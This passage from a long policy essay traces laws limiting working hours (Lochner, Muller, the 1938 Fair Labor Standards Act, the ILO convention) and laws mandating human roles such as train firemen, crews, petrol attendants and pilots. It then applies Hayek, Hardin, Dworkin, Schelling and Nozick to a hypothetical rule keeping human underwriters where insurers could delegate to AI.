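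Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes went further and would have upheld the law even if it were a first step towards regulating everyone's hours, because he did not think the Constitution contained an economic theory. "The Fourteenth Amendment does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics," he wrote, citing one of Spencer's earlier books. Across the three appeals, judges cast eleven votes for the law and ten against it.

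### The modern defence of Lochner

For decades American lawyers have cited the decision as an example of judges imposing their own politics. Libertarian scholars have challenged this view, partly by asking who gained from the law. In Bernstein's account, Germans dominated the bakers' union and many established bakeries, where a ten-hour day was already common. The small cellar bakeries that the law would hurt most belonged largely to recent Jewish, Italian and French immigrants. One factory inspector wrote in a report that cleanliness was "entirely foreign" to Jewish and Italian bakers. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of Rehabilitating Lochner*, by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, similarly describes the law as an attempt by one class of bakers to stifle its rivals.

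Kens, in a work also titled *Lochner v. New York* (2005), disputes the claim that unions and large bakeries conspired to pass the law, and says nobody has produced evidence for it from the time. Most bread bakeries had fewer than four employees. He gives more credit to reformers campaigning against slum housing, and points out that the bill passed 120–0 in one house and 20–0 in the other.

Bernstein cites a newspaper report that large Brooklyn bakeries were "heartily in favor" of bakery legislation, but the report dates from February 1896, when the Act was already in force and the owners were supporting amendments to it. It shows that they welcomed the law, but not that they helped bring it about. Peckham suspected hidden motives, but his opinion never mentions competition between bakers. Even if the union wanted to stop other bakeries from undercutting its members, that would prove little,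 because humane mill owners in Thackrah's time had wanted protection from the same kind of competition.

Bernstein also defends the principle behind the decision. Judges had long held that people had a right to be free of arbitrary laws and of laws that favoured one group over another. The Supreme Court used the same reading of "liberty" in the 1920s to protect the teaching of foreign languages and the right to choose a private school, and later judges built on those rulings to protect the use of contraception. The constitutional scholar Akhil Amar replies, in *“De-habilitating” Lochner*, that Bernstein never answers the main charge, that the Court treated redistribution from rich to poor as illegitimate. Amar allows that the decision may have been plausible in 1905 but finds it much less so after 1913, when Americans amended the Constitution to permit an income tax that could take more from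 the rich.

Bernstein is right that courts need some way to protect liberties the Constitution does not list, but they don't have to protect all of them equally. The European approach described in the first section leaves governments more room on economic policy. Under that approach, a court could defend private schools and still let New York limit bakers' hours.

### From Muller to Darby

The Court allowed an exception within three years. In *Muller v Oregon* (1908) it unanimously upheld a law that limited women in factories and laundries to ten hours of work a day. Louis Brandeis, the lawyer for Oregon, submitted more than a hundred pages of medical and official reports on the effects of long hours. Without overruling *Lochner*, the Court held that women needed protection that men did not, because of their physique and their role as mothers. The state therefore won by accepting the idea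 Mill had rejected, that women were less able than men to make their own bargains. Justice George Sutherland later agreed with Mill that women could bargain as well as men, as Law & Liberty's *Rehabilitating Lochner* recounts.

In *Bunting v Oregon* (1917), the Court upheld a ten-hour day for both men and women in mills and factories. The law let employers add up to three hours if they paid one and a half times the normal wage, but a flour mill had kept a man at work for thirteen hours without the extra pay. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three as a health measure and did not mention *Lochner*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) writes in *Reply* that between 1905 and 1937 the Court did not think states had the power to set maximum hours. *Bunting* is hard to reconcile with that summary, although the justices did remain hostile to minimum wages and struck down one for women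 in Washington, D.C., in 1923.

The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *West Coast Hotel v Parrish* (1937). Elsie Parrish, a hotel chambermaid in Washington State, sued for the difference between her pay and the state's minimum wage for women, and won five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the Constitution does not mention freedom of contract and that liberty is subject to reasonable regulation in the interests of the community. He added that when employers pay too little to live on, taxpayers must make up the difference. This gave the law a basis in harm to other people, which Peckham had not found in the bakers' case. Teaching American History's *Lochner v. New York* describes *West Coast Hotel* as effectively overruling *Lochner*.

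The Depression had made it harder to believe that low-paid workers chose their terms freely. The result also depended on Justice Owen Roberts, who had voted against a similar New York law the year before. He cast his vote in private in December 1936, before President Franklin Roosevelt announced a plan in February 1937 to add justices to the Court, though many people assumed that Roberts had given in to this threat. Congress later rejected the plan.

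By then states could regulate hours and wages, but a state that did so still had to compete with those that did not. In 1916 Congress had tried to keep goods made by children out of trade between states, but the Court had ruled that it lacked the power. *United States v Darby* (1941) overturned that ruling. A Georgia lumber company had broken new national rules on wages and overtime, and the Court unanimously upheld the rules. It held that Congress could stop companies from using trade between states to compete through poor working conditions. In effect, the ruling let Congress protect states that regulated from being undercut by states that did not.

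### A price on long hours

The rules in *Darby* came from the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2000), in the *Monthly Labor Review*, reports that the Act took three sessions of Congress to pass. Most businesses opposed it, Southern Democrats often joined Republicans against it, and the unions were divided. Grossman, in *Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938*, reports that the industries the Act covered employed only about a fifth of the labour force. The historian Risa Goluboff puts the figure at 33% in BackStory's *The Birth of the Minimum Wage*. By either figure, the Act left out most workers, including farm and domestic workers.

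The Act set a minimum wage of 25 cents an hour and a standard week of 44 hours, which fell to 40 by the end of 1940. Unlike New York's earlier ban on long hours, it still let employers ask adults to work longer, but they had to pay one and a half times the normal wage for each extra hour.

Suppose a man earns 40 cents an hour and works 50 hours a week, which costs his employer $20. With a 40-hour standard week, the last ten hours cost 60 cents each and the total rises to $22. The employer can pay the extra $2, send the man home after 40 hours, or cut the basic wage to about 36.4 cents, at which 50 hours with overtime again cost $20. If he cuts the wage, the Act changes neither the man's hours nor his total pay, only the rates on his payslip. But the employer cannot make this cut if the man already earns the minimum wage.

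*Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act* (Costa, 2000) compared wholesale trade, which the Act covered, with retail trade, which it did not. Cutting the standard week by 5%, roughly from 42 hours to 40, reduced the proportion of people working more than 40 hours by at least 18%. In the South the proportion fell by 23% among men and 43% among women. Costa found that employers lowered basic wages, but not by enough to cancel the cost of overtime. Southern employers had less room to lower them because wages there had started much lower and the new minimum had pushed them up.

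Shorter hours did not create the extra jobs the New York bakers had once hoped for. Costa thinks the overtime rule may have increased employment in wholesale trade but the minimum wage probably reduced it. The study covers two trades, and its comparison assumes that hours in both would otherwise have moved together during a decade that included a world war. It is still much better evidence than anyone has about the effect of the early Factory Acts.

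It also suggests that many employers obeyed, since a rule they ignored would not have shortened hours. The 1938 Act required employers to keep records of wages and hours, which government inspectors could examine. Workers could sue for unpaid overtime and collect double the amount owed, even years after leaving the job. New York bakers who testified against their employers had risked their jobs and lodging with no prospect of such compensation.

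### The eight-hour convention of 1919

Congress could bind every American state, but no legislature could bind competing countries. A government that shortened the working day on its own might see its exporters lose business to countries that had not. The peace treaty of 1919 set up the International Labour Organisation (ILO) to improve working conditions and help with this problem. The ILO's founding constitution warned that any nation that failed to adopt humane conditions stood in the way of others that wanted to improve theirs.

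The International Labour Organisation's first treaty, the *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* (1919), limited work in industry to eight hours a day and 48 a week. It came into force in June 1921, but only for countries that ratified it. According to Hansard (1924), the record of debates in the British Parliament, only five countries had done so by June 1924, including India, where the treaty allowed a 60-hour week.

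Some governments ratified on condition that their rivals did too. Hansard (1938) lists the terms. France would be bound only once Germany and Britain had ratified, and Italy only once Germany, Belgium, France, Britain and Switzerland had. Austria required ratification by the main industrial states of Europe and the neighbours it traded with. A conditional promise is a sensible response to a collective trap, because the state that makes it takes no risk. If all the main competitors had made one, the promises would have taken effect together. But Britain and Germany never ratified, so the French and Italian promises never took effect. By March 1938 eighteen states had ratified outright, none of them among the largest industrial powers.

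Although the treaty failed, several governments limited hours through national law. France, Italy, Japan and Poland had national limits by March 1924, a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1924). Germany, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries had also passed eight-hour laws. These laws varied in scope, and some were probably weaker than the treaty. Competition evidently made governments cautious about binding themselves, since they could relax a national law if foreign competition became severe but could not easily do so with a treaty. Belgium accepted the risk of being bound and had ratified without conditions by 1927, according to Hansard (1927), although France, Germany and Britain were still holding back.

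### The American laws and the five conditions

Elected legislatures passed all the American laws, but many of the people affected had no vote. Women in Oregon could not vote when the state limited their hours in 1903. When Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938, Southern states still kept most black citizens from voting, and the Act excluded the farm and domestic work that many of them did. Those exemptions also made the Act less general than the second condition requires. Courts could review all of these laws, and did so vigorously.

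New York's law meets the third condition fairly well if most bakers wanted it. Their union's long campaign suggests they did, although some bakers helped their employers evade the law. The women-only law in *Muller* does not meet the condition, because the Court upheld it partly on the view that women could not protect themselves. The 1938 Act overrides fewer people's wishes than either law, since a worker who wants a longer week can have one if the employer will pay overtime.

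The strongest liberal objection to New York's law is that a milder law was available. New Jersey passed a similar limit for bakers in 1896 but allowed two extra hours a day in emergencies, for extra pay. The New York union signed contracts that provided for overtime, even though the law prohibited it. So although the state could regulate bakers' hours, as Harlan argued, Peckham was right to criticise the lack of any exception. The law upheld in *Bunting* and the 1938 Act both regulated hours while allowing overtime for extra pay.

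The fifth condition was hard to meet in cellar bakeries, where an inspector checking the workplace might also be walking into someone's bedroom. The 1938 Act relied more on payroll records and workers' lawsuits, so officials could enforce much of it without watching anyone. Opponents could campaign freely against both laws.

### Spencer's prediction

Spencer was right that regulation would spread. American limits on hours began with small groups such as miners and bakers and reached much of the economy within about forty years. The British state took over the railways in 1948, as he had predicted.

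But he was wrong that nobody could reverse the process. After American employers complained in the 1940s that courts were counting too many activities as paid working time, Congress passed a law to narrow the 1938 Act (Encyclopedia.com, *Fair Labor Standards Act*). Britain sold its railways in the 1990s. Both countries kept their elections, courts and opposition parties throughout.

Of the countries that had eight-hour laws by 1924, Germany, Austria, Portugal and Latvia became dictatorships before the Second World War. Switzerland and Sweden remained democracies, as did Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands until Germany invaded them. Since similar laws preceded both outcomes, limits on working hours can't explain much of the difference. Soviet Russia came closest to the society Spencer feared, with officials controlling industry and people's private lives. That supports his warning about state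 ownership of the whole economy, a warning Friedrich Hayek would develop in the 1940s. But Russia became that society through revolution and civil war, rather than through the gradual accumulation of factory laws.

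## Laws that kept human workers where machines could replace them, 1907–2026

In the same years that laws limited working hours, many American states began requiring railways to staff trains with a minimum number of crew, even where machines had taken over part of the crew's work. Laws like these create a mandated human role, a legal requirement that a person perform, decide or supervise something a machine could do. They are the nearest precedent for requiring an insurer to keep its human underwriters, and some lasted long enough to show what happens to the person's job as the machines improve.

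### The third brakeman

Brakemen once walked along the roofs of moving trains to set the brakes by hand, and stepped between cars to couple them. By 1907 air brakes and automatic couplers did much of this work. That year Arkansas passed a "full-crew" law for freight trains of more than 25 cars on lines of at least 50 miles. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court in *Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Ry. Co. v. State*, the law required a crew of six, including a fireman and three brakemen, "regardless of any modern equipment of automatic coupler and air brakes". A 1913 law added similar rules for moving cars in city yards. According to *Missouri Pac. R. v. Norwood* (1935), the early dispute was about the third brakeman and the third yard helper, whom the railways considered unnecessary.

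The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Arkansas's 1907 crew law in *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railway Company v. State of Arkansas* (1911), treating it as a safety measure that was not purely arbitrary. Justice Harlan, who had dissented in the bakers' case, wrote the opinion. The Court upheld the state's crew laws again in 1916 and 1931.

### The fireman on the diesel engine

The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the furnace. Diesel engines have no furnace, but when railways switched to diesel the firemen stayed in the cab, under union agreements in most states and by law in some. Their unions said they were still needed to watch the track, pass signals, make repairs while the train was moving and take over if the engineer collapsed. The railways answered that other crew members could do all of this on freight trains, and called the post "featherbedding", which means paying for work nobody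 needs.

In 1959 the major railways announced that they would decide crew sizes themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co.* (1966) recounts what followed. A presidential commission failed to settle the dispute, and by July 1963 the country was days from a national rail strike. President Kennedy told Congress that the railways needed fewer workers, but that the public should share the cost rather than leave it all to the men who lost their jobs. Congress sent the dispute to a seven-member board, whose decision would bind both sides for up to two years. *Time* called it the first peacetime arbitration Congress had imposed.

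The board ruled in November that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard engines were "not necessary". It eliminated 90% of the posts, with its two union members dissenting, The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported. The railways had to cut the jobs gradually. The unions could choose which 10% of crews kept a fireman, on grounds of safety or excessive workload, according to the National Mediation Board's *PEB 177 Report* (2025).

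The board also required any yard engine run without a fireman to have a working dead-man control, a device that stops the engine when the driver lets go. The presidential commission had recommended the same thing in 1962, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). Both bodies recognized that the fireman mattered because he could stop the engine if the driver couldn't, and that the device could do this instead.

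None of this affected the state laws. A railway spokesman told the Senate that full-crew laws in 13 states protected 25.9% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service, or about 8,500 jobs if Time's total is right. The railways sued to overturn the Arkansas laws and won in a lower court, which found that the extra men had "no substantial effect on safety" and cost far more than they were worth.

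The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the evidence was conflicting and that elected representatives, rather than judges, should decide how much to pay for safety. Railway accidents rose between 1964 and 1966 as crews shrank, but accidents had already been rising. The arbitration board had found no evidence that firemen were paid to do nothing. Black also doubted the railways' figure of $7.6 million a year for the cost of the Arkansas laws. The figure covered the extra men's wages but left out what the railways would have to spend without them, such as overtime and the allowance for engineers who worked alone.

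Black's opinion does not settle whether Arkansas had made a good decision. The firemen did some useful work, but that is a low standard, since almost anyone in a locomotive cab can keep a lookout. A stricter test is whether anyone would have created the post for those duties if it had not already existed. The commission and the arbitration board both thought that, for most freight trains, no one would have.

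### Two people on a three-mile train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor handles almost everything else. Some smaller railways now run trains with one person. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration, the national safety regulator, required at least two people unless a one-person crew would be "as safe or safer".

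The rule has several exceptions. Small and regional railways can keep one-person operations that are at least two years old, and can start new ones that carry no hazardous materials. They must notify the FRA and fit an alerter, which sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. The largest railways must submit a risk assessment and get the FRA's approval for one-person operations. The FRA publishes the assessment for comment and normally decides within 120 days.

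The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person crew rule in 2016, three years after a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule* reports that the head of the FRA at the time cited a study commissioned by the railways' association. A court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and the agency later proposed the rule again.

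In August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. The majority accepted that the FRA had little statistical evidence, but held that a regulator need not wait for crashes before acting. The agency had relied on research into how crews share mental work, on the growth of trains to almost three miles in some cases, and on accounts from railway workers. One former engineer described how a conductor ran out onto the nose of the engine and scared a small child off the track after the child did not react to the horn or the bell.

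Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. She pointed out that the FRA had not named any accident caused by having one crew member instead of two, and that Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed to the Quebec disaster. The FRA had also stressed that accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. But nearly all large freight trains had at least two people aboard in those years, so the increase is weak evidence for requiring two.

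The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork. It included no wage costs because the largest railways already use two-person crews on their main lines. The railways replied that the real cost is the money they could have saved by using one-person crews. Both positions make sense, and the actual cost depends on how readily the FRA approves such crews. If it approves every sound application, the rule costs little. The railways say the approval standard is almost impossible to meet, but the court found that they offered no support for this claim.

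Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. The FRA admitted in 2016 that it had no reliable data on whether one-person crews were more or less dangerous. In 2019 that lack of data counted against the rule, but since 2024 large railways that want to run trains with one person have had to show that it is safe. Mill would have put the burden on those who wanted the restriction. The best argument for putting it on the railways instead is that a mistake could kill dozens of people who never agreed to the risk.

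The rule remains in force and has support in both parties. The engineers' union, BLET, thanked the Trump administration for defending the rule, which was issued under President Biden, in court. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54–11 to add a two-person requirement to a transport bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that Trump supported the measure while seeking union votes for the midterm elections. Davis's *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) says the full House had not voted on the bill by early November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress.

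### Petrol attendants in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon followed in 1951. The stated reason was that drivers might start a fire by smoking, spilling fuel or leaving the engine running, while a trained attendant would not. In New Jersey, established stations also lobbied for the ban because a dealer, Irving Reingold, had opened a large self-service station and was undercutting them by a few cents a gallon.

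The safety argument weakened as pumps gained automatic shut-off valves and drivers in almost every other state began filling their own tanks without a clear increase in fires. Oregon's legislators added other reasons to the statute over the years, including slippery forecourts, fumes, the needs of disabled drivers and youth unemployment. Some of these concerns are reasonable, but the growing list suggests that the original argument no longer persuaded many people.

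Most estimates put the effect of self-service bans on petrol prices at a few cents a gallon. Simple comparisons between states are misleading, because New Jersey's low fuel taxes long kept its petrol cheap despite the ban. The bans preserved some jobs. The economists Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek found that self-service stations in the United States employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than full-service ones. The difference was not larger partly because self-service stations still needed someone to take payment.

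Oregon relaxed its ban on self-service gas in rural counties first, then ended it statewide in 2023. In the more populous counties, stations must still staff at least half of their pumps and charge the same price at all of them. That left New Jersey as the only state with a ban. Polls there have found that most drivers like being served. Stations could offer the service without a law if drivers would pay extra for it, but in states that allowed the choice, most drivers used the cheaper self-service pumps.

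### The second airline pilot

American airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, and large airliners elsewhere also carry two. Autopilots do most of the flying in cruise, so manufacturers and some airlines have asked whether one pilot could fly alone for part of a long flight while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned research on this and concluded in 2025 that it could not yet be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included fatigue, the lone pilot falling ill, and having no colleague to catch mistakes.

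On a Lufthansa flight to Seville in February 2024, the co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and for about ten minutes nobody was in control of an aircraft with 205 people on board. The autopilot kept the plane steady through an uneventful stretch of flight until the captain got back into the cockpit and diverted to Madrid. The passengers still needed a second pilot to decide where to go and to land.

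Many airliners once carried a flight engineer, and pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit of newer jets. In 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two people could fly those jets safely, and airlines gradually eliminated the third position. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses, so the need for a second pilot will have to be reviewed in the same way.

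### Useful work or only a wage

Unions have defended all of these posts except the petrol attendant's, which station owners did most to protect. Critics give this union support too much weight. People whose wages depend on a job have a reason to exaggerate its value, but they also know what it involves, and the employers who call it useless have money at stake too. Support from people with nothing to gain is more informative. In the train case, a firefighters' union whose members would earn nothing from the second job warned that an engineer working alone might fail to tell rescuers what a burning train was carrying.

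Comparisons between places with and without the role are better evidence, where they exist. For petrol, the comparison is easy to make and counts against the bans on self-service. Trains should have been just as easy to study, because some states kept full crews after 1963 while others let them shrink. Yet the lower court in the Arkansas case found the accident statistics unsatisfactory "either way", and in 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration still had "little insight" into the safety effects of state crew laws. Most European freight trains run with only a driver, but they are much shorter than American ones.

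The worst failing of Arkansas's law was that it required no review. Its wording also ruled out any allowance for better brakes and couplers. Repealing it required a political fight, and in 1958 voters decisively chose to keep it. The 2024 rule lets a railway challenge the requirement whenever it has a safer system, and a railway that wins approval must report safety data every year. Those reports could eventually provide the missing safety comparison.

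### The laws and the five conditions

Legislatures passed the state laws and could repeal them, as Oregon's legislature did. The federal crew rule meets the first condition less directly because an agency wrote it under broad powers that Congress granted in 1970. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew itself. Passing the House bill would resolve that objection.

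All the rules were public and open to challenge in court, but Arkansas's were not very general. They exempted all 17 railways that operated only within the state and covered ten of the 11 that crossed its borders. The Supreme Court accepted the distinction partly because trains on the short lines were slower. The federal rule relies on case-by-case approval. Officials can abuse that power, but published applications and judicial review make abuse harder.

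The rules requiring train crews and pilots satisfy the third condition if those workers make passengers and people who live near the tracks safer. The bans on self-service petrol mostly protected drivers from their own carelessness. Saving the attendants' jobs is also a doubtful justification, at least for Mill, who held in *On Liberty* that people who lose out in fair competition have no right to be protected from it.

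Most of these laws fail the fourth condition, that no milder means would do. The dead-man control could replace the fireman's most important remaining duty in the yards, and the 1963 award showed that a railway could phase out jobs instead of keeping them forever. Better pumps and a staffed option were milder alternatives to the petrol laws. The 2024 crew rule comes closer to passing because it allows any arrangement that is equally safe. The two-pilot rule passes for now because regulators looked for a milder arrangement and could not show that one was safe enough.

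Inspectors could enforce these laws without surveillance of anyone's private life, by counting the people on a train or seeing who was pumping gas. But a headcount shows only that someone is present. If a law required every insurer to have a human underwriter, an inspector could confirm that she was at her desk but not whether she had ever changed a decision.

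## Theories of agreed restraint and warnings about state power, 1944–1990

Campaigners for shorter hours or full train crews mostly argued about one trade at a time, but between 1944 and 1990 economists and philosophers looked for general principles. Some asked when people need a rule to get what they all want, and others asked how much power a government can take before it endangers the people it is trying to help.

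### Hayek on planning

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist working in London, argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government that plans an economy will end by ruling arbitrarily, however good its intentions. At the time, many people in Britain wanted wartime planning to continue in peacetime.

Planners of a whole economy must rank everyone's needs against everyone else's, deciding, for example, whether children should get more milk or farm workers better wages. People in a free society have never had to agree on such a ranking, so the legislature cannot write one into law. It leaves the decisions to officials and tells them to do what is "fair" or "reasonable". But an official who decides how many pigs to raise or which coal mines to keep open has no general rule to apply, and must choose between particular people. Whatever he decides is legal, but nobody can predict it,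 and he can use his power to help some people and harm others.

Hayek thought this power would reach far into private life, because people depend on other people's work for almost everything they do. A government that sets wages and controls entry to each occupation can decide who gets which job, and someone it turns down has no other employer to try. If it also controls foreign currency, it can stop its citizens from travelling abroad or buying foreign books.

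Hayek thought a free society could adopt some regulations, including factory laws, which Spencer had described as steps toward slavery. In *The Road to Serfdom* he called limits on working hours "fully compatible with the preservation of competition", provided that they bind all producers equally and are not a hidden way to control prices or output. He thought limits that met these conditions should be judged only by whether their benefits outweighed their costs. He also accepted a guaranteed minimum of food, shelter and clothing, and state help with insurance against sickness and accidents.

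Hayek compared good laws to a highway code, which tells drivers how to behave but not where to go. A law that lets only human underwriters refuse insurance would resemble a highway code. A board that decided which insurers could automate which tasks, on whatever terms it thought fair, would be much closer to planning.

Hayek's argument is least convincing on countries that plan only part of their economies. He believed that a mixture of planning and competition would work worse than either, and pointed out that the rule of law in Germany had been declining for some time before Hitler took power. But the British government that nationalised the railways and coal mines also kept wartime rationing for years, and voters then removed it in a free election. Hayek could reply that Britain never planned its whole economy, but then we cannot tell from his argument how much planning is too much.

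### Hardin and Dworkin on agreement

The American biologist Garrett Hardin worried more about too little restraint. His essay *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes herders who share a pasture. Suppose there are ten of them, and an extra cow earns its owner £10 but does £15 of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, £1.50, so he gains £8.50. If all ten add a cow, each ends up £5 worse off.

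Hardin did not expect appeals to conscience to work, since they would restrain only the conscientious. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected, and used taxes as his model. Nobody enjoys paying taxes, but most people accept compulsory ones because a voluntary system would favour those who didn't pay.

But a majority vote is not mutual agreement. The herders who lose may have agreed to a system of voting, but they have not agreed to the restriction. Hardin's formula also puts no limit on what a majority may restrict. He used it mainly to argue for limiting how many children couples may have, which is far more serious than limiting how many cows a herder may graze.

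In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin did not consider a law like Mill's nine-hour limit paternalistic, because the compulsion gives people something they already recognise as a benefit.

Dworkin thought some real paternalism was acceptable too. He argued that rational people would accept some limits on themselves in advance, as a kind of insurance against their own ignorance or weakness, just as Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. Dworkin put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and required them to use any alternative that did not restrict liberty, even an expensive one. But Odysseus gave the order himself, while a government that relies on what rational citizens would agree to has no such order and can easily mistake its own opinion for theirs.

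Some citizens do give something like the order. Levmore (2014), in *Internality Regulation Through Public Choice*, argues that people often use the government to help themselves. Smokers who hope to quit may support a tobacco tax, and workers may support safety laws so that they do not have to compete by accepting more risk. But the tax also falls on smokers who do not want to quit, so some people's wish for help does not justify binding everyone.

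Levmore also suggests a way to find out what people want. If a law has made everyone try helmets, and people still reject them after they no longer have to worry about what others think, the government should relax the law.

### Schelling's hockey players

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling (1973), gave a more exact account of when people need a rule. It began with a 1969 *Newsweek* report that most hockey players still refused to wear helmets after a stick had injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. The star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, while others thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage or feared that opponents would laugh at them. One player admitted that going without a helmet was foolish but said he did it because the others did. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said.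 Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would start wearing one whatever anybody thought, but Schelling noted that he hadn't.

Schelling then described a general model in which many people each choose between two actions, and each person's result depends on his own choice and on how many others choose each way. One case is a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. It is an exact form of what we have called a collective trap, and it has four conditions:

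1. Everyone has the same choice and the same payoffs.
2. Each person does better without restraint, whatever the others do.
3. Each person does better the more the others restrain themselves.
4. There is a number k, greater than one, such that people who restrain themselves do better than if nobody did, but only if there are at least k of them.

A viable coalition is the smallest group, of k people, whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. If k equals the whole population, an agreement benefits its members only if it includes everyone. If k is smaller, a group of that size can gain without the others' cooperation, though its members will resent the outsiders, who benefit from the group's restraint without restraining themselves.

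Schelling contrasted this dilemma with choices such as which side of the road to drive on. Once all drivers expect one another to keep left, nobody gains by keeping right. People may need help to switch sides, but afterwards the rule needs little enforcement. In the dilemma, everyone who keeps the rule is still tempted to break it.

### A hundred firms

Suppose 100 insurers each decide whether to delegate their underwriting to AI. A firm that holds back pays an extra 30 a year (in thousands of pounds, say) in wages to keep its human underwriters. It also benefits each of the other firms by 1, perhaps by training people they can later hire.

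Let r be the number of *other* firms that hold back. A firm that delegates earns r, and one that holds back earns r − 30.

| Other firms that hold back (r) | Earnings if it delegates | Earnings if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 31 | 31 | 1 |
| 99 | 99 | 69 |

In every row, a firm earns 30 more by delegating, so every firm delegates and all earn nothing. If none delegated, each would earn 69. A similar problem appears in later models of firms racing to automate.

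The threshold k is the smallest number of firms that can hold back and each earn more than the zero they earn when everyone delegates. If 31 firms hold back, each has 30 partners and breaks even. With 32 firms, each has 31 partners and earns 1, so k is 32. The other 68 firms earn 32 each without giving up anything.

Those 68 could form a coalition of their own. If 32 of them also held back, each would earn 33 instead of 32. But Schelling found that a coalition can be too large. If 69 firms hold back at the start, they earn 38 each, while the other 31 earn 69 each by delegating. Those 31 would still earn 69 if they all joined, so they have no reason to. Voluntary restraint can therefore stop well short of the whole industry.

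Suppose next that the industry has two trade associations with 50 members each, and each can make its members act together. If both hold back, every firm earns 69. If only one does, its members earn 19 and the others earn 50. Each association now does better by holding back whatever the other does, since its members earn 69 rather than 50 if the other holds back, and 19 rather than 0 if it doesn't. But a single firm that secretly stops holding back still gains 30, so the associations have to be able to discipline their members.

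A law must also deter violations. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, a firm that delegates illegally will pay a tenth of the fine on average, so the fine must exceed 300 to outweigh a gain of 30. If they catch only one in a hundred, it must exceed 3,000. The same calculation applied to mill owners in Rochdale, who paid a pound when magistrates convicted them. Schelling pointed out that enforcement also depends on whether anyone can observe individual choices or only the total. An insurer that leaves a human signature on every file makes its delegation very hard to observe.

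New competitors can also spoil an agreement. Schelling imagined a harbour that becomes congested when more than 40 ships use it. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to sail only a third of the time, they put 30 ships in the harbour, and the ten who refuse bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, everyone would have to agree to keep the total at 40. A country that limits AI in insurance might have the same problem if new or foreign firms could enter its market freely.

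The model also counts only the firms' earnings. If automated insurers would have charged customers less for cover, part of the 69 that each firm earns may come from those customers. Hayek had warned that employers and workers in one industry can easily agree on a restriction at the expense of consumers, because the loss is spread over so many people. Schelling remarked that the people who solve a dilemma may be racketeers keeping a code of silence or businesses organising a monopoly. Insurers' support for a restriction therefore does not show that it is good for the public.

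### Firms that prefer to delegate

So far we have treated all firms as identical, but some managers dislike automation, while others would gladly automate even if nobody else did, like the many executives in Peck's survey who trusted AI more than they trusted themselves.

Suppose ten of the 100 firms have almost no underwriters left, so holding back would cost each of them 120 instead of 30. If the law makes everyone hold back, the other 90 firms still earn 69 each, but these ten lose 21 each, which is worse than the zero they earned when everyone delegated. The industry is no longer in a collective trap as defined earlier, because universal delegation does not leave every firm worse off than universal restraint would. In one of Schelling's diagrams, as much as 90% of a population could gain by holding back together, but no coalition could win over the other 10%.

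A government could exempt the ten firms. The exempt firms would then earn 90 each and the others 59 each, for a total of 6,210, compared with 6,000 if the law bound everyone. The total is higher with the exemption because each of the ten firms loses 120 by holding back, while the other 99 firms together gain only 99 from its restraint.

But every firm would like to be exempt, and officials cannot easily tell which ones are exaggerating their costs. They could charge for the exemption. At a price of 50, an ordinary firm would not pay to save 30, but one of the ten would pay to save 120. The American overtime rule of 1938 works similarly, because only employers who really need the extra hours will pay for them. A fine can have the same effect by accident. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, a fine of 310 averages 31 per violation, which is enough to deter the ordinary firms, but the ten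 would break the law and pay the fine when caught.

### Nozick on people who never agreed

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to binding people like the owners of those ten firms. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. Each of your 364 neighbours takes a day to play records and tell amusing stories, and you sometimes enjoy listening. Nozick said you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because people cannot create an obligation by giving you something you never asked for.

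By the same reasoning, an insurer does not owe other insurers the same restraint just because it benefits when they keep their underwriters. A majority vote would not have satisfied Nozick either. He told a story about a slave whose many masters gradually give him more freedom and finally let him vote with them on how they will treat everyone. He then asked when the man stopped being a slave.

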